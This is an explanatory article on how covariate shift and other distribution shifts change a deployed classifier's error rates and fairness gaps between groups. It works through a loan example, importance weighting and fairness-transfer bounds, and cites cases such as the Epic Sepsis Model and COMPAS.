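# Covariate shift and bias amplification in deployed machine learning models, and what drift detection and fairness audits can show

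## What are covariate shift, bias amplification and fairness audits?

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as borrowers who will repay a loan and those who won't. Developers fit it to past cases whose outcomes they know, test it on other cases from the same pool, and then release it for use on new people. If those people differ from the ones in the training data, the model can make more mistakes than its test results suggested, and the extra mistakes can fall more heavily on one group than on another. Covariate shift is one way the new data can differ from the old. Bias amplification is a separate problem, in which some models exaggerate group differences already present in their training data. In a fairness audit, the developer, the user or an outsider systematically measures how a system's results differ between groups.

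In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely installed tool that warns staff of possible sepsis, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that a change in the mix of patients may have caused the problem, but notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources.

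A simpler example is a lender whose model predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. The inputs, X, are what the lender knows about the applicant, such as income, job and credit history. The outcome, Y, is whether the applicant repays, which may take years to find out. The prediction, Ŷ, usually comes from comparing a score between 0 and 1 with a cut-off, and the lender approves everyone who scores above it. Group membership, G, such as sex or ethnicity, may or may not be among the inputs. The source is the data the developers used to train and test the model, and the target is the data from its actual use.

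### How the data can change

In covariate shift, the distribution of a model's inputs, which statisticians call covariates, changes while P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs, stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons. The images look different, but the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat". For the lender, covariate shift might occur when an advertising campaign brings in more self-employed applicants, who are as likely to repay as similar applicants were before.

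Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a translation system built on text from one region may pick the wrong word in another. The lender would face concept shift if a recession made people with the same income and history default more often. In an extreme case, every label could flip while the inputs stayed the same, and the textbook chapter points out that nobody could then detect the change from the inputs.

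Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. The usual example is diagnosis from symptoms, where more patients have flu in a bad winter but flu still produces the same symptoms. The textbook's rule of thumb is to assume covariate shift when the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

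Demographic shift is a change in the groups' shares of the population. For example, women's share of operations at US veterans' hospitals rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023 (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging algorithmic bias*).

These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) simulates demographic shift only by reweighting the groups, but this also changes the overall distribution of inputs if the groups differ in their typical inputs. Covariate shift can also change how often outcomes occur. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes "pure" covariate shift, in which outcomes stay as frequent as before, from "mixed" covariate shift, in which their frequency changes. A lender that attracts riskier applicants will see defaults rise even though applicants of each type repay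 as they used to, and could easily mistake this for concept shift.

Authors also disagree about the term. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey of methods, uses covariate shift for any change in the distribution of X. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a change in the distribution of the inputs given their causes, and reserves "exclusive covariate shift" for the case where only P(X) changes. One of its examples is a different camera. In skin diagnosis the disease is a cause of the image, so a new camera changes what each disease looks like, and P(Y|X) may well change too. A method that assumes P(Y|X) is stable could then fail under what its users call covariate shift. Below, the term refers only to the strict case, where only P(X) changes.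 Schrouff and colleagues also describe compound shifts, in which several things change together. For example, a new device might produce different images and also reach a healthier set of patients.

Whether the strict condition holds depends on which inputs are recorded. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives examples of how losing information in the inputs can affect it. Suppose that repayment depends on income and savings, but the lender records only income. New applicants have the same incomes as earlier ones but lower savings. With both inputs recorded, this is covariate shift. In the lender's records, the inputs look unchanged but repayment at each income has dropped, which is concept shift.

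### Measuring differences between groups

The simplest measure of a classifier is its error rate, the share of cases the model predicts incorrectly. It counts both false positives and false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome for whom the model predicts it. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome for whom the model predicts it, and the false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate. A group gap is the difference between two groups on a given measure, so a claim about "the gap" is unclear unless it specifies the measure.

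Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The impact ratio expresses the same comparison as a fraction. *The Rules of the City of New York*, which regulate automated hiring tools, define it as a category's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected category. If 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men get an interview, the women's impact ratio is 0.8.

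*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds, but it violates demographic parity whenever the outcome is more common in one group than in another.

Calibration concerns the score behind the prediction. Within each group, about 70% of the people whom the model gives a 70% chance of repaying should repay. Otherwise, a lender would have a reason to interpret the same score differently depending on the person's group.

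A fairness audit can establish different things depending on which metrics it computes. Demographic parity and the impact ratio need only predictions and group labels, while error rates, equalised odds and calibration also need the true outcomes. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires bias audits of hiring tools to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. A tool could do well on these measures and still pick the wrong candidates far more often in one group.

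### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that both findings could be true and that, given the data, one made the other almost unavoidable.

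Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members with the outcome, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of positive predictions that turn out correct. The true positives then make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false positives by the share of people without the outcome, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

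FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In Chouldechova's data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV were 65% and FNR 35% in both groups, the formula would give false positive rates of 36% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

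Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores. They required scores to be calibrated within each group. They also required the average score to be equal across groups among people with the outcome, and equal across groups among people without it. These conditions can all hold exactly only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if the data are close to one of those cases.

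Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds when groups have different base rates, such as different shares of suitable job candidates. Suppose a hiring test passes 80% of suitable candidates and 10% of unsuitable ones in both groups, which satisfies equalised odds. If half of the first group and 30% of the second are suitable, the test passes 45% of the first group and 31% of the second, an impact ratio of 0.69. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, concludes that practitioners have to choose which trade-off to accept in their own setting. Base rates can also change after a model is deployed, so measures that agreed at launch may disagree a year later even if the model hasn't changed.

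### Three meanings of "amplifying bias"

*Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) argues that we still understand too little about how AI researchers use the word "bias". The phrase "amplifying bias" has the same problem, and people use it to mean at least three different things.

Bias amplification can mean that a model's predictions are more skewed than the labels. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for students still learning English, measures it as the gap between groups in the model's predictions minus the gap in the data. If human markers give high scores to 30% of fluent students and 20% of learners, and the model gives them to 34% and 15%, the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 19, so the amplification is 9 points. There are several competing metrics, and *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) credits Zhao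 and colleagues with the first.

People also speak of amplification when a gap between groups grows after deployment. The medical literature calls this fairness drift, which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines as performance that drifts differently across subpopulations. Measuring it means comparing the model's results at two dates, without reference to the skew of the original labels. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, warns that overall accuracy can look steady throughout, and adds that most of the audit literature evaluates a model at a single point in time.

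The remaining use of the term is for a loop in which decisions shape later data. The textbook chapter gives the example of a lender that finds Oxford shoes associated with repayment and sneakers with default, and lends accordingly. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, but none has become more creditworthy. Deployment can also change who appears in the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, describes a model of a user base with two groups, in which deployment changes the groups' proportions but nothing else about the users. Such loops differ from what *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls deployment bias, where harm comes from how people turn predictions into decisions, for instance when a human decides with the help of a system whose designers assumed full automation. Deployment bias can occur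 without any change in later data.

From here on, "bias amplification" means only predictions more skewed than the labels, "fairness drift" means a change over time in a deployed model's gaps between groups, and "feedback loop" means decisions that alter later data. These can occur separately. A model that reproduces the skew of its labels exactly may still develop a wider error gap when its applicants change, and a model that exaggerates the skew may do so by the same amount for years. Bias amplification is measured by comparing predictions with labels, and fairness drift by comparing results from two periods. Identifying a feedback loop requires some way to tell what the later data would have looked like without the model.

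### The loan example

Suppose most of the lender's applicants have a common profile, such as a salaried job and a long credit history, and the rest have a rare one, such as irregular income and a short history. Group A makes up 80% of applicants and Group B the other 20%. The rare profile occurs in 10% of Group A and 20% of Group B. In both groups, the model errs on 5% of applicants with the common profile and 25% of those with the rare one. For 10,000 applicants, these invented figures give the following results.

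| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Common profile | 7,200 | 1,600 | 8,800 |
| Rare profile | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Errors, common profile | 360 | 80 | 440 |
| Errors, rare profile | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Error rate | 7% | 9% | 7.4% |

The error rate is 2 percentage points higher for group B only because more of its applicants have the rare profile. That profile's share is 10 points higher in group B, and its error rate is 20 points higher than for other applicants, which gives a gap of 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. Applicants with the same profile face the same risk of error in either group, so removing group membership from the inputs would not close the gap.

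The example does not separate good applicants refused from bad ones approved, so it cannot be used to tell whether the model satisfies equalised odds. It does show that the overall error rate can change while the gap between the groups' error rates stays the same. If group B grew from 20% to 50% of applicants and nothing else changed (a pure demographic shift), the overall error rate would rise from 7.4% to 8% and the gap would remain 2 points.

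## Why does a model make more mistakes when only its inputs change?

A classifier's overall error rate is an average. At each input x the model has some chance of being wrong, e(x), and the overall rate counts each of these chances in proportion to how common the input is:

error rate = Σ P(x) × e(x)

Under covariate shift, the error rate for a given input, e(x), does not change, because the model makes the same prediction as before and P(Y|X) is the same. Only P(x) changes. The overall error rate rises if inputs with a high e(x) become more common, and falls if they become less common.

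The lender's source data were 88% common profile and 12% rare, which gave an error rate of 0.88 × 5% + 0.12 × 25% = 7.4%. Suppose an advertising campaign changes the split to 60% and 40%. The error rate rises to 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 25% = 13%, even though the model and its error rate for each profile are unchanged. If the campaign had instead attracted salaried people and moved the split to 95% and 5%, the error rate would have fallen to 6%. The extra errors may affect one of the two groups more than the other, because the rare profile is more common in that group.

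Some of the high error on the rare profile may be unavoidable. If a quarter of these applicants default, and nothing in the lender's records distinguishes them from the rest, any model using those records will be wrong about at least 25% of the applicants with this profile. Any error above that minimum is misfit, which a better model could reduce using the same inputs.

### Why a fitted model is worse at some inputs

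Developers fit a model by choosing, from a family of functions, the one with the lowest average loss on the source data. The loss is a numerical penalty for each inaccurate prediction. Common inputs make up most of the average, so if no function in the family fits every input well, the chosen function tends to fit common inputs better than rare ones.

Fitting a straight line to a curve shows the effect. Suppose the true relation is y = x², and nearly all source cases are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. The line with the smallest average squared error is then close to y = x − 1/6, which is off by at most 1/6 in that range. At x = 2, however, it gives about 1.8 when the true value is 4. If nearly all the cases lay between 1 and 2 instead, the best line would be close to y = 3x − 13/6, which is as accurate there as the first line is between 0 and 1.

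Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) argue in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that flexible models often cope better with new populations than simple ones, even though simple models have less room to pick up quirks of the training data. An overly simple model may fit only a restricted region of the inputs. They predicted which participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, were smokers, training on 90,000 people and testing on 9,000, sometimes with a different age distribution. Predictions for older people got worse when the training sample was younger. Gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, beat a linear model with or without the age shift.

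A model flexible enough to fit the true relationship can still be inaccurate for people who were rare in its training data, because it had few examples to learn from. If a lender estimates the repayment rate for some profile from 25 past applicants, the standard error can be as large as 10 percentage points. With 2,500 applicants, it is at most 1 point.

When the training data contain no examples of a certain kind of input, the model's predictions for it depend on how the model happens to extrapolate. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a model trained to predict heart failure using data only from men. The model will also make predictions for women, but its developers can't use that data to check them.

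### When the model has the right form

Statisticians call a model well specified if some function in its family matches the true P(Y|X) exactly, and misspecified otherwise. A straight line, for example, is misspecified for y = x². *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that when the inputs change, the best way to fit a misspecified model, given enough data, is to weight each source case by how much more common its input is in the target than in the source. If the model is well specified, it is best to use no weights.

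Tian (2024) argues in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides, that source and target share the same best model in the well-specified case. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If 80% of applicants with some profile repay, a prediction of 80% has a lower expected loss than any other number. The true function makes the best prediction at every input, so it has the lowest average loss however common each input is. Ordinary fitting on the source data will therefore approach this function as the data grow.

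The error rate of such a model can still rise if the new cases' outcomes are harder to predict. The result only means that weighting would not help.

How much data is enough also depends on the shift. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) analyses maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. For a large set of well-specified problems, the method's avoidable loss in the target shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of source cases. The loss is larger when the source data carry little information about the parameters that matter in the target. No other method can do better by more than a constant factor, even if it uses target data.

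In practice, developers rarely know whether their model is well specified. Even a large neural network, which can represent very many functions, may not be. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) point out that most of the theory suggesting flexible models need no weights had assumed that they were well specified (*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*). They studied kernel ridge regression, which ranges from linear models to very flexible ones depending on its settings. Without weights, it converges to the best approximation of the truth for the source inputs, which can differ from the best one for the target inputs even when the model is flexible. For example, a family of smooth functions cannot exactly match a relation with a sudden jump. Still, greater flexibility usually brings a model closer to the well-specified case, which fits with experiments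 in which large networks cope better with shifts.

### Importance weighting

The correction for a misspecified model uses the importance weight, the ratio of an input's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source:

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

Multiplying the source frequency by w(x) gives the target frequency, so a weighted average over source cases has the same expected value as a plain average over target cases. Developers can therefore fit the model by minimising the weighted loss, (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × lossᵢ. They need inputs but not outcomes from the target to work out the weights, and they can use the same weights to estimate the model's error in the target.

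The lender's weights are 0.60/0.88 ≈ 0.68 for the common profile and 0.40/0.12 ≈ 3.33 for the rare one. In 1,000 labelled source cases, the model makes 44 errors on the 880 with the common profile and 30 errors on the 120 with the rare one. After weighting, the 44 errors count as 30 and the 30 errors count as 100, which gives 130 errors per 1,000, the 13% calculated above.

Whether weights would also improve the lender's model depends on its form. If it makes a separate prediction for each profile, refitting it with weights changes nothing, because it can already fit each profile without making the other's prediction worse. Weights help when the model has to compromise between profiles. Dockès and colleagues found this pattern in their smoking predictions, where weighting improved the linear model under an age shift but made gradient boosting worse. They attribute this to gradient boosting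 being flexible enough to capture the relation at all ages already, so the weights only added variance.

#### The cost in variance

A few heavily weighted cases can dominate the result, which makes it less precise. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. *FOSSIL* (2025), a paper on learning from small and unbalanced datasets, connects it to Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s. The lender's 1,000 weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,742, so the effective sample size is about 1,000²/1,742 ≈ 574. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that, in general, a larger average squared weight means a smaller effective sample. If the rare profile had made up only 1% of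 the source, its weight would be 40, and the effective sample size would be about 61.

Even 574 is too high for some purposes. The derivation in the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) replaces each case's squared deviation from the mean with an overall average, which assumes that the deviations are unrelated to the weights. For the lender they are related, because errors vary most on the rare profile, which also has the large weight. The full variance calculation for the 13% estimate gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, the same as about 390 labelled cases from the target would give.

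One remedy is to weight only partially, by raising each weight to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). With a power of 0.5, the lender's model would be fitted as if 23% of applicants had the rare profile, and the effective sample size would be about 894. Partial weighting corrects less of the shift but makes the fit more stable. Shimodaira noted that with moderate samples the best power lies between the extremes. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) fits a model at each of several powers and averages the results. It proves that, for a misspecified model and with enough data, this average predicts as well as the best possible mixture of those fits.

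#### What the weights can't repair

For reweighting to work, every input that can occur in the target must also occur in the source, a condition known as overlap. Otherwise, the formula divides by zero. No weights can make Dockès and colleagues' all-male dataset representative, because it has no women to count more heavily. Source cases of a kind that never occurs in the target do no harm, because they get a weight of zero.

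The weights also correct only for changes in recorded inputs. Weighting the lender's applicants by income would not correct for a drop in savings that its records don't show. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) describes the same problem for text. A shift may involve facts about the writers that the text does not contain, or details that are lost when a language model turns the text into numbers. Weighting can then make performance in the target look better than it is. The paper derives an upper limit on the resulting error, but the limit depends on how strongly the missing variables matter, which no one can determine from the available data.

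### Two real changes in inputs

One case is the Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts Michigan paused early in the pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Across the 24 hospitals, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, leaving patients who were sicker on average, which the study found could explain the higher share.

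That part of the change looks like covariate shift, but more alerts do not necessarily mean more mistakes, and the study did not measure accuracy. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the Michigan alerts spurious, but their letter gives no error rates. They also write that the shift "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". A fever that once pointed to a bacterial infection could now come from COVID-19, so the case also involved concept shift. Recording COVID-19 infection as an input might have restored a stable relationship, but there would have been no overlap for infected patients, since no patient in the model's original data had the disease.

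The pause was temporary. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original model was triggering alerts at Michigan again before the hospital adopted a second version. The study's data on that version begin in November 2024. The original was a penalised logistic regression, a fairly simple model, while the new version uses gradient boosting, which is more flexible. The new version did better at all four health systems studied, but the developer had also changed how the model was trained and adapted it to each site, so the improvement can't be attributed to flexibility alone. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

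The other case comes from high school admissions in New York City. In *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) trained models on applicants from 2021 to predict who would get into 199 programmes, and tested them on applicants from 2022. In the second year, most students had the highest possible grade, which they call "a severe covariate shift". Many of the models' predictions for screened programmes, which select partly on grades, failed badly. These were research models. The city's tool for applicants simulates the admission rules directly and does not use machine learning.

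Because the programmes have a fixed number of seats, the chance of admission for a student with a given record changed along with the grades. If 100 top-grade students apply for 100 seats, all of them get in. If 200 apply the next year, half are turned away, although they have the same grade as the students admitted a year earlier. This fall in the chance of admission is concept shift, even though the school's rules are the same. Dong and colleagues kept the rules the same by using a simulator to apply the 2022 rules to both years.

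They also ran a test that separates the two kinds of shift. They mixed applicants from 2021 and 2022 in varying proportions, simulated who would get in from each pool, and measured accuracy on the 2021 applicants separately. Under covariate shift alone, adding 2022 applicants would not affect that accuracy. Accuracy on the 2021 applicants stayed roughly constant under invented admission rules with no limit on seats, but fell on average under rules with a limit.

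For screened programmes, the method of turning scores into predictions made a large difference. Models that predicted admission for everyone above a fixed score did badly in 2022. A logistic regression did much better when the researchers ranked all applicants by its scores and predicted admission for only as many as there were seats, because the cut-off then rose as competition increased.

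## How does a change in inputs widen the gap between groups?

A group's error rate works like the overall one, except that it averages over the inputs of that group's own members:

error rate of group g = Σ P(x | g) × e(x)

P(x | g) is the share of group g's members who have input x. If the model is equally likely to be wrong about any two people with the same input, whatever their group, the groups' error rates can differ only because some inputs are more common in one group than in the other. In the lender's source data, the rare profile made up 10% of group A and 20% of group B, which gave error rates of 7% for group A and 9% for group B.

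Suppose an advertising campaign reaches only group B, and half of that group's applicants now have the rare profile. Group B's error rate rises to 0.50 × 5% + 0.50 × 25% = 15%. Group A's stays at 7%, so the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 8. The model has not changed, and applicants with each profile repay as often as before. The overall error rate rises only from 7.4% to 8.6%, because group B makes up 20% of applicants.

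The overall change in inputs does not determine the gap between groups. The earlier campaign moved the whole pool to 60% common and 40% rare profiles, with an overall error rate of 13%. If everyone in group B and a quarter of group A then had the rare profile, the error rates would be 25% for group B and 10% for group A. If nobody in group B and half of group A had it, the overall rate would still be 13%, but the error rates would be 5% for group B and 15% for group A, so group A would be worse off.

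Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model for predicting hospital readmissions that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. The small overall difference could hide a harmful drop in some subgroup. They split a subgroup's change in average loss into two parts. With errors as the loss, the split is:

change = Σ [P_target(x | g) − P_source(x | g)] × e_source(x) + Σ P_target(x | g) × [e_target(x) − e_source(x)]

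The first sum is the effect of the group's new inputs, and the second is the effect of any change in the error rate at each input. For group B, the first is 6 points and the second is zero. If a recession had also raised the rare profile's error rate from 25% to 30%, group B's error rate would be 17.5%. The new inputs would account for 6 points of the increase and concept shift for the other 2.5. The lender would need some outcomes from the target to calculate the second sum.

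### One model, many possible gaps

The table shows what happens to the lender's error rates under several changes, each starting from the source data.

| Change | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 9% | 2 | 7.4% |
| Half of group B has the rare profile | 7% | 15% | 8 | 8.6% |
| Half of group B has it, and nobody in group A does | 5% | 15% | 10 | 7.0% |
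| Only 10% of group B has it | 7% | 7% | 0 | 7.0% |
| Its share rises by 20 points in both groups | 11% | 13% | 2 | 11.4% |
| Group B grows to half of all applicants | 7% | 9% | 2 | 8.0% |

As in the source data, the gap is always 20 points times the difference between the groups' shares of the rare profile. A shift widens the gap if it moves those shares apart and narrows it if it brings them closer. If both shares rise equally, both groups' error rates rise and the gap stays the same.

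Two of the shifts reduce the overall error rate to 7.0%, but one closes the gap and the other makes it five times as wide. A lender who tracked only the overall rate would think the model had improved equally in both cases.

The last row is the pure demographic shift described earlier, in which the overall rate is 7% plus 2 percentage points times group B's share. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* proves the equivalent result for selection rates. If a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of another, the overall selection rate falls in a straight line from 80% to 40% as the second group's share grows from 0% to 100%. The slope of the line is the gap between the two groups' selection rates, so demographic shift leaves the overall rate unchanged only if that gap is zero, meaning the model satisfies demographic parity.

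Experiments show a similar contrast between changing the groups' shares and changing the groups themselves. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) tests models that output a set of possible answers and measures how often the set contains the right one. When only the groups' shares changed, this rate varied by at most 3.7 percentage points for the worst-served group under a single cut-off. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) instead changes the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs. Accuracy in the worst-performing group dropped notably for most training methods. Some of these methods are designed to protect the worst group, but they assume that the distribution within each group stays the same.

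#### Whether the gap is the model's fault

When groups have the same P(Y|X) but different mixes of inputs, even a model that predicts every outcome as well as the inputs allow will generally perform better on average for one group than another. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show this in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*.

One suggested method is to reweight the whole population to match each group's inputs before comparing it with that group. If the lender reweights all applicants to group B's new 50/50 mix, the overall error rate is 15%, the same as group B's own, so the difference in profiles explains the entire gap. In US census data, differences in inputs explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted income than when they predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

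The model can still cause part of a gap that disappears in this comparison. Pfohl and colleagues point out that even an arbitrarily bad model would show no gap, as long as it ignored group membership and P(Y|X) was the same in each group. The lender's reweighted comparison looks the same whether the 25% error rate on the rare profile is unavoidable or due to misfit.

### Why less well represented groups are more exposed

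Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, use the term asymmetric covariate shift for a shift in which one group's inputs change and the other's do not. In the loan example, where only group B changes, the conditions are:

P_target(X | G = B) ≠ P_source(X | G = B)

P_target(X | G = A) = P_source(X | G = A)

P_target(Y | X, G) = P_source(Y | X, G)

The last condition includes G because outcomes may differ between groups even among people with the same recorded inputs. After the campaign, group B's share of applicants with the rare profile rises from a third to 56%. If applicants with that profile repaid less often in group B than in group A, their overall repayment rate would fall, even though the rate within each group had not changed. A lender that didn't record group membership would mistake this for concept shift.

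Havaldar and colleagues argue that asymmetric shift occurs when the training data cover one group thoroughly but only part of the other's range. Their example is a model that predicts whether people will click on an advertisement. Small and medium-sized businesses spend less on advertising than large ones, so the training data contain fewer clicks on their advertisements. After deployment, clicks on their advertisements then differ more from the training data than clicks on large businesses' advertisements do.

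Part of this is ordinary sampling error. If 5% of a group's members have some profile, a random sample of 20 members has a 36% chance of including none of them, while a sample of 200 will almost certainly include some. The group itself may not have changed. The developers had too few of its members in their data to represent it well, so the model's first large batch of real cases includes people whom the source data missed.

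A group with poor coverage is therefore more likely to have new inputs, which a model tends to get wrong. Its errors are also easier to overlook. When group B moved to the 50/50 mix, the overall error rate rose from 7.4% to 8.6%. If group A had moved instead, it would have risen to 13.8%.

Group size alone does not cause a shift, though. Under covariate shift, a small group's error rate stays the same if the distribution of its inputs does, and a large group's inputs can be the ones that change.

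### When a gap carries over to new data

To see what happens to demographic parity and equalised odds in the loan example, suppose the lender approves everyone with the common profile and refuses everyone with the rare one. This fits the earlier error rates if 5% of applicants with the common profile default and 25% of those with the rare profile would have repaid. The campaign then has the following effects.

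| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who would repay (base rate) | 88% | 81% | 60% |
| Selection rate | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 97% | 94% | 79% |
| False positive rate | 38% | 21% | 6% |

The demographic parity gap grows from 10 points to 40. The gap in true positive rates grows from 3 points to 18, and the gap in false positive rates from 16 to 31.

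Schrouff and colleagues list conditions under which such gaps stay the same. The demographic parity gap carries over if each group's inputs have the same distribution in the target as in the source:

P_target(X | G) = P_source(X | G)

The equalised odds gap carries over if the inputs also keep their distribution within each combination of group and outcome:

P_target(X | Y, G) = P_source(X | Y, G)

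For the lender, the second condition means that within each group, repayers have the same mix of profiles as earlier repayers, and defaulters have the same mix as earlier defaulters. Statisticians write the two conditions as X ⊥ S | G and X ⊥ S | Y, G, where S marks whether a case comes from the source or the target and ⊥ means "is independent of". The conditions work because a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so if the inputs for a set of people keep the same distribution, the predictions about them do too.

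A covariate shift that changes a group's mix of inputs breaks the demographic parity condition by definition. Unless the inputs determine the outcome exactly, it also breaks the equalised odds condition, because Bayes' rule implies that P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) can both stay the same within a group only if its base rate and mix of inputs also stay the same.

Both conditions are sufficient to keep the gap unchanged, but neither is necessary. When the rare profile's share rises by 20 points in both groups, the lender's selection rates fall from 90% and 80% to 70% and 60%. Both groups' mix of inputs has changed, and the gap is still 10 points only because the two changes happen to cancel out.

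Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021) use the same conditions in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* and note that only the one for demographic parity can be tested without outcomes from the target population. Once the lender has the new applicants' inputs and groups, it can also measure the demographic parity gap directly, so the condition is more useful before deployment, when the developers have to judge which parts of the population might change. Both conditions can fail at once, as Schrouff and colleagues concluded for a skin-diagnosis model moved from the United States to Colombia.

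### How far demographic parity can move

If the first condition fails, it is still possible to limit how far the demographic parity gap can grow. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, prove the following bound for two groups under covariate shift:

target gap ≤ source gap + Σ √(β_g × (1 − β_g) × Var(w_g))

The sum runs over both groups, and β_g is group g's selection rate in the source. The importance weight w_g(x) is calculated within the group as P_target(x | g) / P_source(x | g), and Var(w_g) is its variance over the group's source cases. The variance is zero if the group's inputs have not changed.

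The proof has three main steps:

1. The change in a group's selection rate equals the covariance between the weights and the predictions, because the rate rises when the model selects people whose inputs become more common.
2. No covariance can exceed the product of the two standard deviations.
3. A yes-or-no prediction with average β has a standard deviation of √(β × (1 − β)).

The bound is the original gap plus the largest possible change for each group. The proof does not use outcomes, so the bound would also hold if P(Y|X) changed.

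In group B, the weights are 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 for the common profile and 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 for the rare one. Their variance is 0.5625, so their standard deviation is 0.75. At a selection rate of 80%, the standard deviation of the selection decision is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so the rate can change by at most 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, or 30 points. Group A's inputs have not changed, so it adds nothing to the gap. The new gap can therefore be at most 10 + 30 = 40 points, which is the gap in the table.

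The bound is much less informative when the shift helps the disadvantaged group, because it depends only on the size of the change, not its direction. If group B moves to 90% common and 10% rare, its selection rate rises by 10 points and the gap disappears, but the bound is 20 points.

#### Why rates near one half are the most sensitive

The term √(β × (1 − β)) is largest when the model selects half the group. It is 0.5 at a selection rate of 50%, 0.3 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.1 at 1% or 99%. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.75, the selection rate could change by up to 37.5 percentage points from a starting rate of 50%, but by only about 7.5 points from a starting rate of 1%. A moderate change in inputs can have a large effect when the model selects half the group because many people are on each side of the decision, but if it selects almost nobody, the few people it selects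 would have to become many times more common to have the same effect.

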